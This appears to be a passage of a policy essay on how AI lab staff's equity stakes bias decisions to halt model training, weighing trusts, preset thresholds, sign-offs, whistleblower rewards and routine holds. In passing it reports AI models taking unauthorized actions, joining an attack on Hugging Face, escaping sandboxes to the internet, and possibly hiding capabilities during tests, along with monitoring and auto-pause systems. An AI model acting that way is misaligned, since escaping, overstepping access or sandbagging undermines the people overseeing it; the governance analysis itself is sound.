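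OpenAI dropped its rule that new staff must work for six months before any equity vests, and xAI had made a similar change, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity vesting requirement for employees* (2025). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, reportedly said this would encourage new employees to take risks without worrying that the company might let them go before their first shares vested. Halting a model is also a career risk, so the change may help a new evaluator speak up, though OpenAI did not make it for that purpose.

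### What an evaluator with $5 million would still lose

The table compares the main options across the same three events. It excludes taxes and uses the assumptions above about the fund and about rivals' shares. The promise to cover losses applies only to halts at the evaluator's own company.

| What the evaluator has | Short pause by employer | Pause by the whole industry | Long halt by employer |
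|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's shares | Loses $25,000 | Loses $250,000 | Loses $1 million |
| Employer's shares, with future pay in cash | Loses $25,000 | Loses $250,000 | Loses $1 million |
| Cash only, after selling every share | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Diversified fund | Loses $500 | Loses $75,000 | Loses $20,000 |
| Rivals' shares only | Gains $6,250 | Loses $250,000 | Gains $250,000 |
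| One-fifth employer's shares, four-fifths rivals' | No loss | Loses $250,000 | No loss |
| Shares that pay only if AI is safe | Loses $25,000 | Loses $250,000 | Loses $1 million |
| Employer's shares and a promise to cover losses | No loss | Loses $250,000 | No loss |

Selling every share is the only option that removes all three losses, and the simplest to explain to an outsider. The diversified fund removes almost as much of the loss from a halt at the evaluator's own company, and people may be more willing to accept it. The losses from an industry-wide pause matter less for an evaluator's daily work, since no evaluator can order one, but those losses could still influence what evaluators tell a government that is considering a pause.

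### Interests that survive a change of pay

People who move between AI companies keep their old shares, as Coxon did with his OpenAI equity. A pay scheme that covered only shares in the current employer would leave out the older ones.

Proposals for outside assessors allow some ties to the companies being assessed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that the lead auditor of an AI developer own no direct equity in it, but asks other team members only to disclose what they own, because many experts in the field hold such equity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) opposes payments that depend on an assessment's outcome, but considers it impractical to exclude everyone with past connections to a developer. A company choosing evaluators from its own staff would have even fewer candidates without such ties.

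Charitable pledges can also leave safety staff with an interest in the share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the value of Anthropic's planned giving depends on its share price. Suppose a longer-serving evaluator sells everything except $1 million in shares pledged to a charity, which the company will match three to one, for a total of $4 million. A long halt that cut the price by 20 percent would cost the charity $800,000. The evaluator's friends on other teams would lose money too, and the evaluator would still have to see them at work.

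A high cash salary also gives safety staff something to lose. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists employees' desire to keep their high pay among the pressures that can compromise a reviewer's objectivity. If an evaluator would earn $400,000 a year less elsewhere for three years, dismissal would cost them $1.2 million. A halt that raised their chance of dismissal by five percentage points would therefore cost them an expected $60,000, more than twice the loss from the short pause on $5 million in shares. Converting equity into salary worsens this problem by increasing the pay they would lose.

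Recent dismissals at OpenAI may have given safety staff more reason to fear losing their jobs. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment, in autumn 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The three said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but the three warned that their former colleagues had become more afraid to speak. Paying those colleagues in cash would not make them less afraid of losing their jobs.

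## Giving the decision to people without shares or to preset rules

An evaluator paid entirely in cash may still fear dismissal or want to please colleagues. If a developer doubts that its staff can put such interests aside, it could give the decision to a *disinterested decision-maker*, a person or body that neither gains nor loses financially from it. It could also adopt rules that stop work when a model reaches a certain level of danger, so that nobody has to volunteer to bear the loss. Anthropic and OpenAI already have parts of both arrangements.

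### Precedents from auditing and government

The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not let an accounting firm audit a company in which the firm has any direct investment. The ban also applies if the investment belongs to a member of the audit team, someone who supervises the team, a partner in the lead partner's office, or a spouse or dependant of any of these people. They may still own a diversified fund that invests in the client. An AI developer that copied this rule would have to apply it to the executives who could overrule a halt as well as to the staff who test models.

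A ban also needs someone to check what people own. In 2000, an investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers found more than 8,000 violations of the independence rules, and nearly half of the firm's partners had reported at least one. Even a firm that obeys the rules has a financial tie to the company it audits, because the company pays its fee.

Federal law makes it a crime for a US government official to take part in a matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside organisation they help to run. Officials may keep small holdings, in many cases up to $15,000 in shares of the companies directly involved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also forbids many of its staff to own shares in certain nuclear businesses. An official who has to sell can postpone the tax on any gain by moving the money into government bonds or a diversified fund. An AI company's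 evaluator who had to sell could not postpone the tax this way, and could owe a lot on shares that have risen as much as Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to a disinterested decision-maker at an AI developer. In its S-1, the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". They hold a single Class T share, which has no claim on the company's money but lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

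Four of the trust's five seats were occupied in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, similarly complains that at least one director appointed by the trust had no visible focus on catastrophic risk.

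Under the federal rule on outside organisations, a trustee who owned no shares could still have a conflict of interest. If the trustee also ran a charity, the rule would require asking whether the charity could expect gifts from Anthropic's founders or staff, whose wealth depends on the share price.

The trustees cannot order a halt, and they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They would have to learn of the danger and persuade the directors they had elected. Those directors could tell Amodei to stop the work and replace him if he refused. If the directors disagreed, the trustees could remove them and elect others. This process might be quick enough to delay training a new model, but it would be far too slow if a model were already breaking into other companies' systems. The staff could also resist, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they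 forced the board to reverse its dismissal of Altman (Fortune, 2026).

The directors who would order a halt may also have a larger financial interest than the trustees. An outside director who receives the planned $325,000 in shares each year would hold $1.3 million in shares after four years at a steady price. If a long halt then cut the price by 20 percent, the director would lose $260,000. That would matter little to Reed Hastings, the billionaire co-founder of Netflix and lead independent director, but it might matter more to others. Anthropic could remove this conflict cheaply by paying all its outside directors in cash.

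The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, so they must rely on its staff or on outside experts to tell them what its models can do.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

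Anthropic has five classes of shares, with different voting rights. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the company's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, people with very large equity stakes can overrule people with none.

| Class | Who holds it | What they vote on | Do they gain when the share price rises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Most shareholder matters, with at most 49.9 percent of the vote | Yes |
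| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | Most shareholder matters, with 50.1 percent of the vote | Yes, through their Class A shares |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | Nearly all do, through their other equity |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |

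The Class F share has no financial value of its own, but according to Financial Express, the seven people who control it each held more than 240 million Class A shares or options at the end of September. Each person's holding was worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so a long halt that cut the price by 20 percent would cost each of them about $4 billion. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so about $800 million of that loss would come out of the part they intend to keep.

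Any four of the seven can decide how the Class F share votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot reach a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders.

The founders cannot use this power to remove the trust's directors, because the Class F share carries no vote on those seats. The founders and employees also could not simply vote down a halt, because the board and the managers it appoints make the decisions about training and releasing models.

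Mowshowitz's claim is more plausible if it refers to changing the trust's powers. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change those powers without the trustees' consent. The final prospectus also sets separate conditions for amending the Class T arrangement, according to the news site Libnanews. If founders and employees can meet those conditions together, they could take away the trust's right to elect directors. The phrase "certain limited matters" leaves it unclear whether the employees' vote covers such a change.

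The terms on which these shares expire fit that interpretation. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if the company that holds the Class F share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then cancels both Class F and Class E without paying for them. Ending the employees' vote at the same time as the founders' makes sense if the two were meant to work together. The trust would keep its right to elect most of the board, so it should become more secure about 18 months after most of the founders leave.

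Until then, the trustees may have to consider whether a dispute over a halt would lead the founders and staff to reduce the trustees' powers. Employees would then be voting on the independence of people who had just lowered the value of the employees' shares. But changing the trust's powers would be public and take time, so it would be a much harder way to restart a training run than a phone call from an executive.

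### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, it can require safety measures, including stopping the release of a model. It can do this even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, and without first replacing any directors.

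This power is clearest for releases. But OpenAI never meant to release the research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a veto over releases would not have prevented that attack. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but its power to halt training or internal use is less clear.

The members' financial interests are hard to establish. OpenAI's independent directors held no equity in 2023, but the company is private and does not have to publish what its directors own now. Some members also had business interests elsewhere in the industry when OpenAI reorganised the committee in 2024. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Another member, Adam D'Angelo, ran Quora, whose service Poe offers models from OpenAI and its competitors. It is hard to predict whether such interests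 would make a member more or less willing to delay a release.

The foundation has a much larger financial interest. After the restructuring, its stake of about 26 percent in the business was worth roughly $130 billion. A 20 percent fall in that value would have left it with $26 billion less to give away. The committee's members would not lose this money personally, but they might feel responsible for it, as an employee who has pledged shares to charity might.

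In theory, the restructuring protects safety decisions from this pressure. When the business's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty can rule out an openly commercial argument for a release, but a director could still sincerely believe that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

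### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that leading developers admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its models and staff. Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The access that the two companies promised would let an evaluator find and report a danger, but neither company is known to have offered the power to stop the work. It is also unclear which organisations will supply the evaluators and who will pay them. If the developer pays and can end the contract, an evaluator who owns no shares still has a reason not to upset the company. If all the developers paid into a common fund for evaluations, evaluators would depend less on any one company, especially if an outside body chose the evaluators.

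Embedded evaluators could be most useful to a body that has power but too little information. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, the trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. Anthropic's staff, almost all of whom own equity, wrote those reports. An evaluator who reported directly to the trustees could tell them what the staff had left out or interpreted too favourably. Another proposal is for the trust to employ its own expert, who would own no equity and whom Anthropic could not dismiss.

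### Thresholds that stop the work

A preset rule could order a halt without anyone having to propose it. Nuclear reactors, for example, shut down automatically if certain measurements leave their permitted range, so no operator has to decide whether a shutdown is worth the lost electricity.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains how such a rule would work for AI. A developer first decides how much risk it will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. It then chooses one measurement of danger, such as the share of test cyberattacks that a model can complete, and another of how well its safeguards work. If the danger measurement passes its threshold, the safeguard measurement must reach a matching level. If it doesn't, the developer pauses training or release until the safeguards improve.

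Anyone who orders a halt under such a rule can tell disappointed colleagues that they only applied a policy the company had already accepted. The company also chooses the threshold before anyone knows which model will cross it. As in the lawsuit experiments, people may judge more fairly before they know which outcome will suit them. Employees may not know a year in advance whether a halt would come just before they were due to sell their shares.

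Existing safety policies are much vaguer. The study scored 12 companies' published policies, and all were below 25 percent on defining the risk the company would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. An evaluator could not safely tell executives that such a policy required a halt, because it left the choice to them.

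The law does not yet make these rules much stronger. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety policy, but what counts as a violation remains unclear. In the earlier example, a short pause cost Anthropic's shareholders $7.5 billion, 7,500 times the largest single fine.

### Releases that need a signature

Another kind of preset rule changes what happens when nobody acts. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so the medicine stays off the market if the reviewers do nothing. Similarly, a developer could hold back a model until a named evaluator signed a statement that it was safe enough.

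An evaluator who uses a right to halt a release has to interrupt something everyone else expects to go ahead. If the release requires their signature, they can withhold it until someone answers their questions. A named signatory also cannot assume that a colleague will deal with the problem, which should reduce the bystander effect. The signature requirement would not remove the evaluator's financial interest, and colleagues waiting for the release would know who was delaying it.

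A company can get around an employee who refuses to sign off on a decision by having someone else sign, as Morton Thiokol did before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that rubber seals might fail in cold weather and advised against the launch. NASA, their customer, objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The managers had a commercial reason to please NASA, because Thiokol was negotiating with the agency over further booster contracts. NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice-president at headquarters signed instead. The seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

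A signature protects people only if executives cannot get it from someone else. A developer could allow only a disinterested body to replace the evaluator who signs, and require the replacement to read the first evaluator's reasons for refusing.

### How financial interests can influence preset rules

People with shares can influence a threshold when the company sets it. They may choose a level that no model is likely to reach for years, or one that depends on what other companies do. Several policies in the framework study measured risk relative to competitors, which could lead the whole industry to lower its standards. In 2025, for example, OpenAI allowed itself to relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

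Even if the threshold is strict, the choice of testing method gives people another way to affect the result. Suppose a company must stop if a model can complete more than 20 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model has a 5 percent chance of completing each task in a single attempt. If testers allow one attempt per task, the model will complete about 5 percent of the tasks and pass. If they allow ten independent attempts and count any success, it will complete about 40 percent, twice the limit. A team that wants to release the model may sincerely think that one attempt is more realistic, while someone worried about a persistent attacker would choose ten.

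Advanced models may also conceal dangerous capabilities during tests, according to the framework study. A tester who suspects this has to decide whether to keep looking, and that decision is as open to motivated reasoning as an ordinary decision to halt work.

Exceptions can undo a rule even when the company has set and measured it properly. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA formally restricted launches because of problems with the booster seals. The manager who imposed the restriction could also waive it, and did so for flight after flight. AI companies can go further and rewrite the rule. The framework study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a revision was sensible or just convenient for the company.

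A disinterested body could control exceptions more easily than it could design every test. It could be required to approve any waiver and publish the reason, and changes to a threshold could apply only to models whose training had not begun. Executives could then correct a bad rule for future models, but they could not change it to release a model that had already broken it.

### The problem of knowing less

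The main objection to moving the decision outside the company is that outsiders know less about the models. Anthropic has thousands of employees, while the trust's four members include people who run other organisations. OpenAI's own engineers took about two months to understand the odd traffic that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. A trustee who heard about it at a quarterly meeting would have been even less likely to recognise the danger.

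Relying on insiders for information also gives them back influence over the decision. If employees with shares decide what to tell the trustees, their motivated reasoning can affect the trustees' decision without anyone lying. If employees describe an incident as an unusual network error, even trustees with no stake in the outcome will probably not halt work.

Outsiders may also be careless about losses they do not share. When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, it let an independent board keep control of the brand's social mission. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune that the board's members could do as they liked "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever," and that the company could not easily remove them. US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension investments from Unilever after a dispute over the brand's politics. An AI developer might fear that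 trustees with no financial stake would halt useful work too readily. Some excess caution may be acceptable in a body meant to prevent catastrophes, but executives will resist it more strongly if they think it is arbitrary.

One reply is to let employees request a review and have disinterested people decide. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government AI project divides the work roughly this way. Employees report what they have seen and do not need to prove that the danger justifies a long delay.

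This should also reduce what employees risk by speaking up. If one in ten requests leads to a long halt, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000 on average by making a request, compared with $1 million by ordering the halt outright. Colleagues may also be less likely to blame someone who asked a question than someone who stopped their work.

The request would have to go directly to the reviewers, since a manager who could dismiss it as trivial would effectively control the decision. The reviewers would also need technical help from people without equity. They would need authority to keep the work stopped while they investigated, so that the developer couldn't finish training or release the model before they reached a conclusion.

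A review still depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. Preset rules can trigger a review automatically when a test result passes a threshold or a model connects to a system it was not supposed to reach, but they would miss dangers that nobody had thought to measure. Most of the companies in the framework study scored close to zero on their commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so for now they are likely to learn of those dangers only if an employee finds them and thinks they are worth reporting.

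## Other motives and cheaper halts

Employees who own shares will therefore still decide whether to report many dangers and whether to stop work because of them. They do not fear injury, but a reward, a professional duty or the threat of a penalty might motivate them instead. A company could also make halts cheaper, so that employees need less motivation to stop work.

### What moved 30 whistleblowers

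Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied people who had similarly acted against their employers' interests. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. They worked out each person's motives from interviews and news reports, and marked a motive as unclear when the evidence was limited.

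Moral reasons played a part in at least 26 cases, and money in only eight. At least ten of the whistleblowers held a grudge. At least 13 had feared retaliation; 17 to 20 suffered it, and six to nine lost their jobs unfairly. At least 14 worried about their social standing, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

Only two seem to have hesitated because a report would harm their organisation. This is mildly encouraging, because damage to the company is what an AI employee with a large equity stake has most reason to fear. But the sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded, so neither list would include someone who kept quiet to protect their shares.

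The whistleblowers were also slow by the standards of AI development. At least 20 first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, which is fairly quick for a three-year fraud, but a developer could train and release a model in a year.

### Paying people to halt

Beri and Baker propose a government office that would pay AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty that resulted from their report. Two US financial regulators already pay 10 to 30 percent, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI staff may need more because they could be giving up very well-paid careers. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the small role of money in these cases is weak evidence against rewards. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments had mixed results on whether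 payment also weakens moral motives.

If California gave whistleblowers 20 percent of the fine for breaking a safety policy, an employee who reported a violation that drew the maximum $1 million fine would receive $200,000. That is eight times what a short pause would cost the imaginary employee with $5 million in shares. An employee who halted the work before the violation would receive nothing, because there would be no fine to share, so they would make more money by letting the violation happen and then reporting it.

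Many dangerous releases might not break any law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests show that the model could help someone make biological weapons. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law, so it might not cover a worried tester at that company. SB 53, which California enacted after LawAI wrote, protects some reports of catastrophic risk but does not pay the people who make them.

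A company could instead pay for halts directly. Suppose it gives $50,000 to anyone whose halt an independent review later upholds. The employee with $5 million in shares would lose $25,000 in a short pause, so a halt would pay if it had a better than even chance of being upheld. A colleague with $500,000 in shares would lose $2,500, so a halt would pay if that chance were above 5 percent. The same bonus could be too small to motivate the richest employees and still encourage needless halts by everyone else.

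Needless halts do more harm than needless reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that false tips matter little as long as the office rejects them, but a halt stops the work before anyone has checked the reason for it. Rewards are therefore better suited to employees who report a danger than to those who can order a halt themselves. Beri and Baker also suggest limiting rewards for auditors, who already have strong reasons to find wrongdoing, and the same reasoning would apply to risk evaluators.

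### Professional duty

Engineers have long had a written duty to the public. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement and endangers life. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, asks its members to report signs of risk in the systems they work on.

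A code of ethics seems to do little by itself. In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical dilemmas, and found that telling participants to consider the computing society's code had no observable effect on their decisions. A structural engineer can lose their licence for ignoring a professional duty, but AI researchers don't need a licence to work.

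A duty to warn outsiders can also conflict with a duty of confidentiality. KJZZ reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property, and OpenAI disputes his account. US trade secret law gives some protection to employees who confidentially disclose a secret to the government or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Researchers who followed a code requiring them to report every serious danger would therefore sometimes take a legal risk.

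### Named sign-off and personal liability

Auditing offers some evidence on whether people judge more carefully when they have to put their name to a decision. In 2009, Britain began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report personally. Carcello and Li (2013) found that companies' accounts then showed fewer signs of manipulation and that auditors expressed reservations more often, though audits also became more expensive. The United States has required audit firms to name the partner since 2017, and Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found no clear improvement. If AI developers required a named person's signature for releases, the effect could easily be small.

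The effect of requiring an evaluator to sign a statement may depend on who reads it. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they expect to justify a decision to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When they know the audience's views, they tend to shift their own towards them. An evaluator who must justify a signature to executives eager for a release may therefore become less independent, while one who answers to a body with no stake in the release may become more careful.

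Personal liability would penalize people for letting dangerous work go ahead. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company must certify its accounts, and either can go to prison for up to ten years for knowingly certifying a false report. A similar law for AI companies could punish a signatory who hid a bad test result. The threat of punishment would partly replace the personal danger that a refinery worker faces.

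Liability for honest mistakes would be harder to justify. If each signature carried a one in 100 chance of a $2 million legal bill, it would cost the signatory $20,000 on average. Careful people might refuse the job, leaving it to someone less worried or less well informed. Those who accepted it might withhold their signature too often, because they would take the blame for a disaster but get little credit for a useful model. The company could promise to pay the bill, but this would remove most of the motive the liability was supposed to create.

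People may also avoid learning things that would oblige them to act. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between getting $6 while a stranger got $1 and getting $5 each. About a quarter took the $6. In another version, the stranger's payment was hidden unless participants clicked a button, which they could do at no charge. Many didn't click, and when the payments were the same as in the first version, nearly two-thirds of participants took the $6.

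An evaluator who is liable only for dangers they know about has a similar reason not to run one more test. To counter this, someone else could set a minimum list of tests, and the evaluator could sign to confirm having seen every result. Sarbanes-Oxley similarly requires executives to certify that they have examined the company's financial controls. Nobody has tested personal liability for approving an AI model, so the case for it rests on these comparisons.

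### Why staff may resist a pause

An employee may also hesitate because a halt would disrupt colleagues' working lives. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post whose author claims to know almost nothing about how AI companies run themselves, argues that an unplanned pause could cause a revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. The researchers who make models more capable would have the least to do during a pause, and they tend to have high status and long-standing connections, so they could rally other staff against the decision.

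If a company paused, its best researchers could also leave for a rival that was still training models. The company would lose them as well as its lead, and its pause would speed up a competitor. Executives who expect this have a reason never to pause, and employees who expect it may see little point in asking them to.

The post recommends giving staff plenty of warning, perhaps with an internal betting market on the chance of a pause within the next year. It also recommends a regularly updated plan for moving people to other work, and paid leave, possibly for several years, for anyone unhappy with the alternatives. One commenter suggests that every employee have a "pause role", a project or team to join if a pause begins. Another thinks moving people would be easier than it sounds, because software companies often reorganise and the staff who run servers or prepare data could carry on much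 as before.

Paid leave would be affordable. At the $850,000 a year assumed earlier for an evaluator, a year's leave for 1,000 researchers would cost $850 million, about 1 percent of what Anthropic raised in its listing. A more serious objection, from a commenter on the post, is that rivals could train new researchers while the company paid its own to stay idle. Leave would slow the movement of skills to competitors for a while, but it wouldn't preserve the company's lead.

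The pauses of 2026 are a partial test of these ideas. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and also gave security tasks to its pre-training researchers. Each reassigned team had security targets to meet. Gizmodo notes that the moves began in early April, months before the company disclosed its models' break-ins. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work while its largest planned runs were on hold.

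Neither company is known to have faced a staff revolt over these changes. That suggests staff will accept a short pause when they have other work and can see the reason for it. It is weaker evidence of how they would react to a pause of a year or more, or to one that a junior employee ordered over the executives' objections.

### Warning recruits about their equity

Companies could start preparing staff for a pause before hiring them. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* proposes telling every recruit that the company plans to pause at some point, and that "the value of your equity might tank" when it does. Staff would then regularly discuss when to stop, and executives would repeat the plan in public.

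The warning would not reduce anyone's loss, but it might discourage people who could not accept the loss from joining. Those who did join would have less reason to feel cheated, and some would presumably negotiate for more cash. Researchers have studied a milder version, in which employers honestly describe a job's drawbacks to applicants. Phillips's 1998 analysis of 40 studies found that this reduces the number of people who quit, but only slightly. A recruit may also forget the warning after four years of rising share prices.

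The same author would like many pauses for testing rather than one final stop. A commenter adds that a company should gradually move more of its staff to safety work as a pause approaches, because jumping suddenly from 2 percent of its effort to 50 percent would be chaotic. Another commenter suggests continuing work on narrower products, such as AI that predicts protein shapes. This would keep some researchers busy and protect part of the company's revenue, but narrow research can also yield ideas that make general models more powerful. No leading developer is known to have adopted the whole plan.

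### A two-day hold and an open-ended stop

A short hold on one training run costs so little that an employee can justify it on weak evidence. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually continue from the last copy. The table compares a two-day hold with an open-ended stop for an employee with $5 million in shares. It assumes, as before, that a scandal would cut the share price by 40 percent. It also assumes that the earlier short pause, which cut the share price by 0.5 percent, lasts six weeks and that a two-day hold costs proportionately less. A hold on one run would probably cost less still.

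| | Two-day hold on one run | Open-ended stop |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed fall in share price | 0.024% | 20% |
| Employee's loss | About $1,200 | $1 million |
| Loss to all shareholders | About $360 million | $300 billion |
| Chance of a scandal above which the halt pays | About 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2 |

The last row assumes that either halt would remove the danger completely. A two-day hold rarely would, but it gives people time to find out whether a longer halt is necessary.

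Suppose a risk evaluator thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a model has a flaw that would cause the scandal, which is far too low to make an open-ended stop worthwhile. The evaluator orders a hold and runs a test that catches 80 percent of real flaws but also fails 5 percent of sound models. If the model passes, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.4 percent and training resumes. If it fails, the chance rises to about 25 percent, easily high enough to justify a short pause. If it also fails a second, independent test of the same accuracy during another hold, the chance reaches about 84 percent, and even the open-ended stop becomes worthwhile. The two holds would cost the evaluator about $2,400 in share value.

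Real tests are seldom fully independent, because a team may repeat its mistakes. The example also leaves out the evaluator's career. On the earlier assumption that dismissal would cost an evaluator $1.2 million, a hold that raised the chance of dismissal by one percentage point would cost them an expected $12,000, ten times the loss on their shares. A small halt is therefore cheap for the person who orders it only if managers treat it as routine.

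### Making short halts routine

The water utility's crews stopped jobs often because nobody made them defend the decision, though another crew could usually finish the work. AI companies have started to make some halts routine by automating them, although someone still has to decide whether the work can continue. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert safety and security staff to worrying activity by a model and pause the work if nobody resolves the alert within 30 minutes, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has built a system that ends a task when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment, then alerts a person.

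Frequent false alarms could undermine such systems. Hospital monitors raise so many that nurses can become slow to respond, and engineers might likewise learn to clear alerts without investigating them. A company could check for this by recording how quickly staff clear alerts and having someone else re-examine a random sample.

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September shows that a somewhat longer halt can have a clear task and an end. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

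When OpenAI paused frontier AI training, it was clear which work was on hold and why, so staff could see what had to happen before training restarted. But OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and said in October that they had not verified the fixes. The pause shows that short halts are workable, but executives ordered it, so it doesn't show that employees would do the same.

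### Halting together

If several companies halt together, none of them has to fall behind, which is why the industry-wide pause in the earlier examples cost shareholders only a quarter as much as a long halt by one company. Futurism reports Anthropic's argument that if a developer paused alone, its safety research would also go out of date as rivals built more powerful models. But no employee can order an industry-wide halt, and competitors that agree to delay products may break competition law. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together, but nobody has built one yet.

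Employees of one company could also act together. Jasmine Wang, another of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" were about 8 to 10 percent of staff at the leading companies, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A company can dismiss three people much more easily than a tenth of its staff. Acting together would not reduce anyone's loss on their shares, but it would reduce the risk of retaliation and make it harder to blame one person for everyone's losses.

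The first person to speak up would still be exposed unless the request stayed secret until others joined. Callisto, a US service for survivors of sexual assault, keeps an entry confidential until a second person names the same attacker. An AI company could similarly let employees privately register a request for a long halt, and send it to reviewers with all the names once 20 people had made the same request. No developer is known to have tried this. The process would be too slow in an emergency, so a single employee would still need the power to order a short hold.
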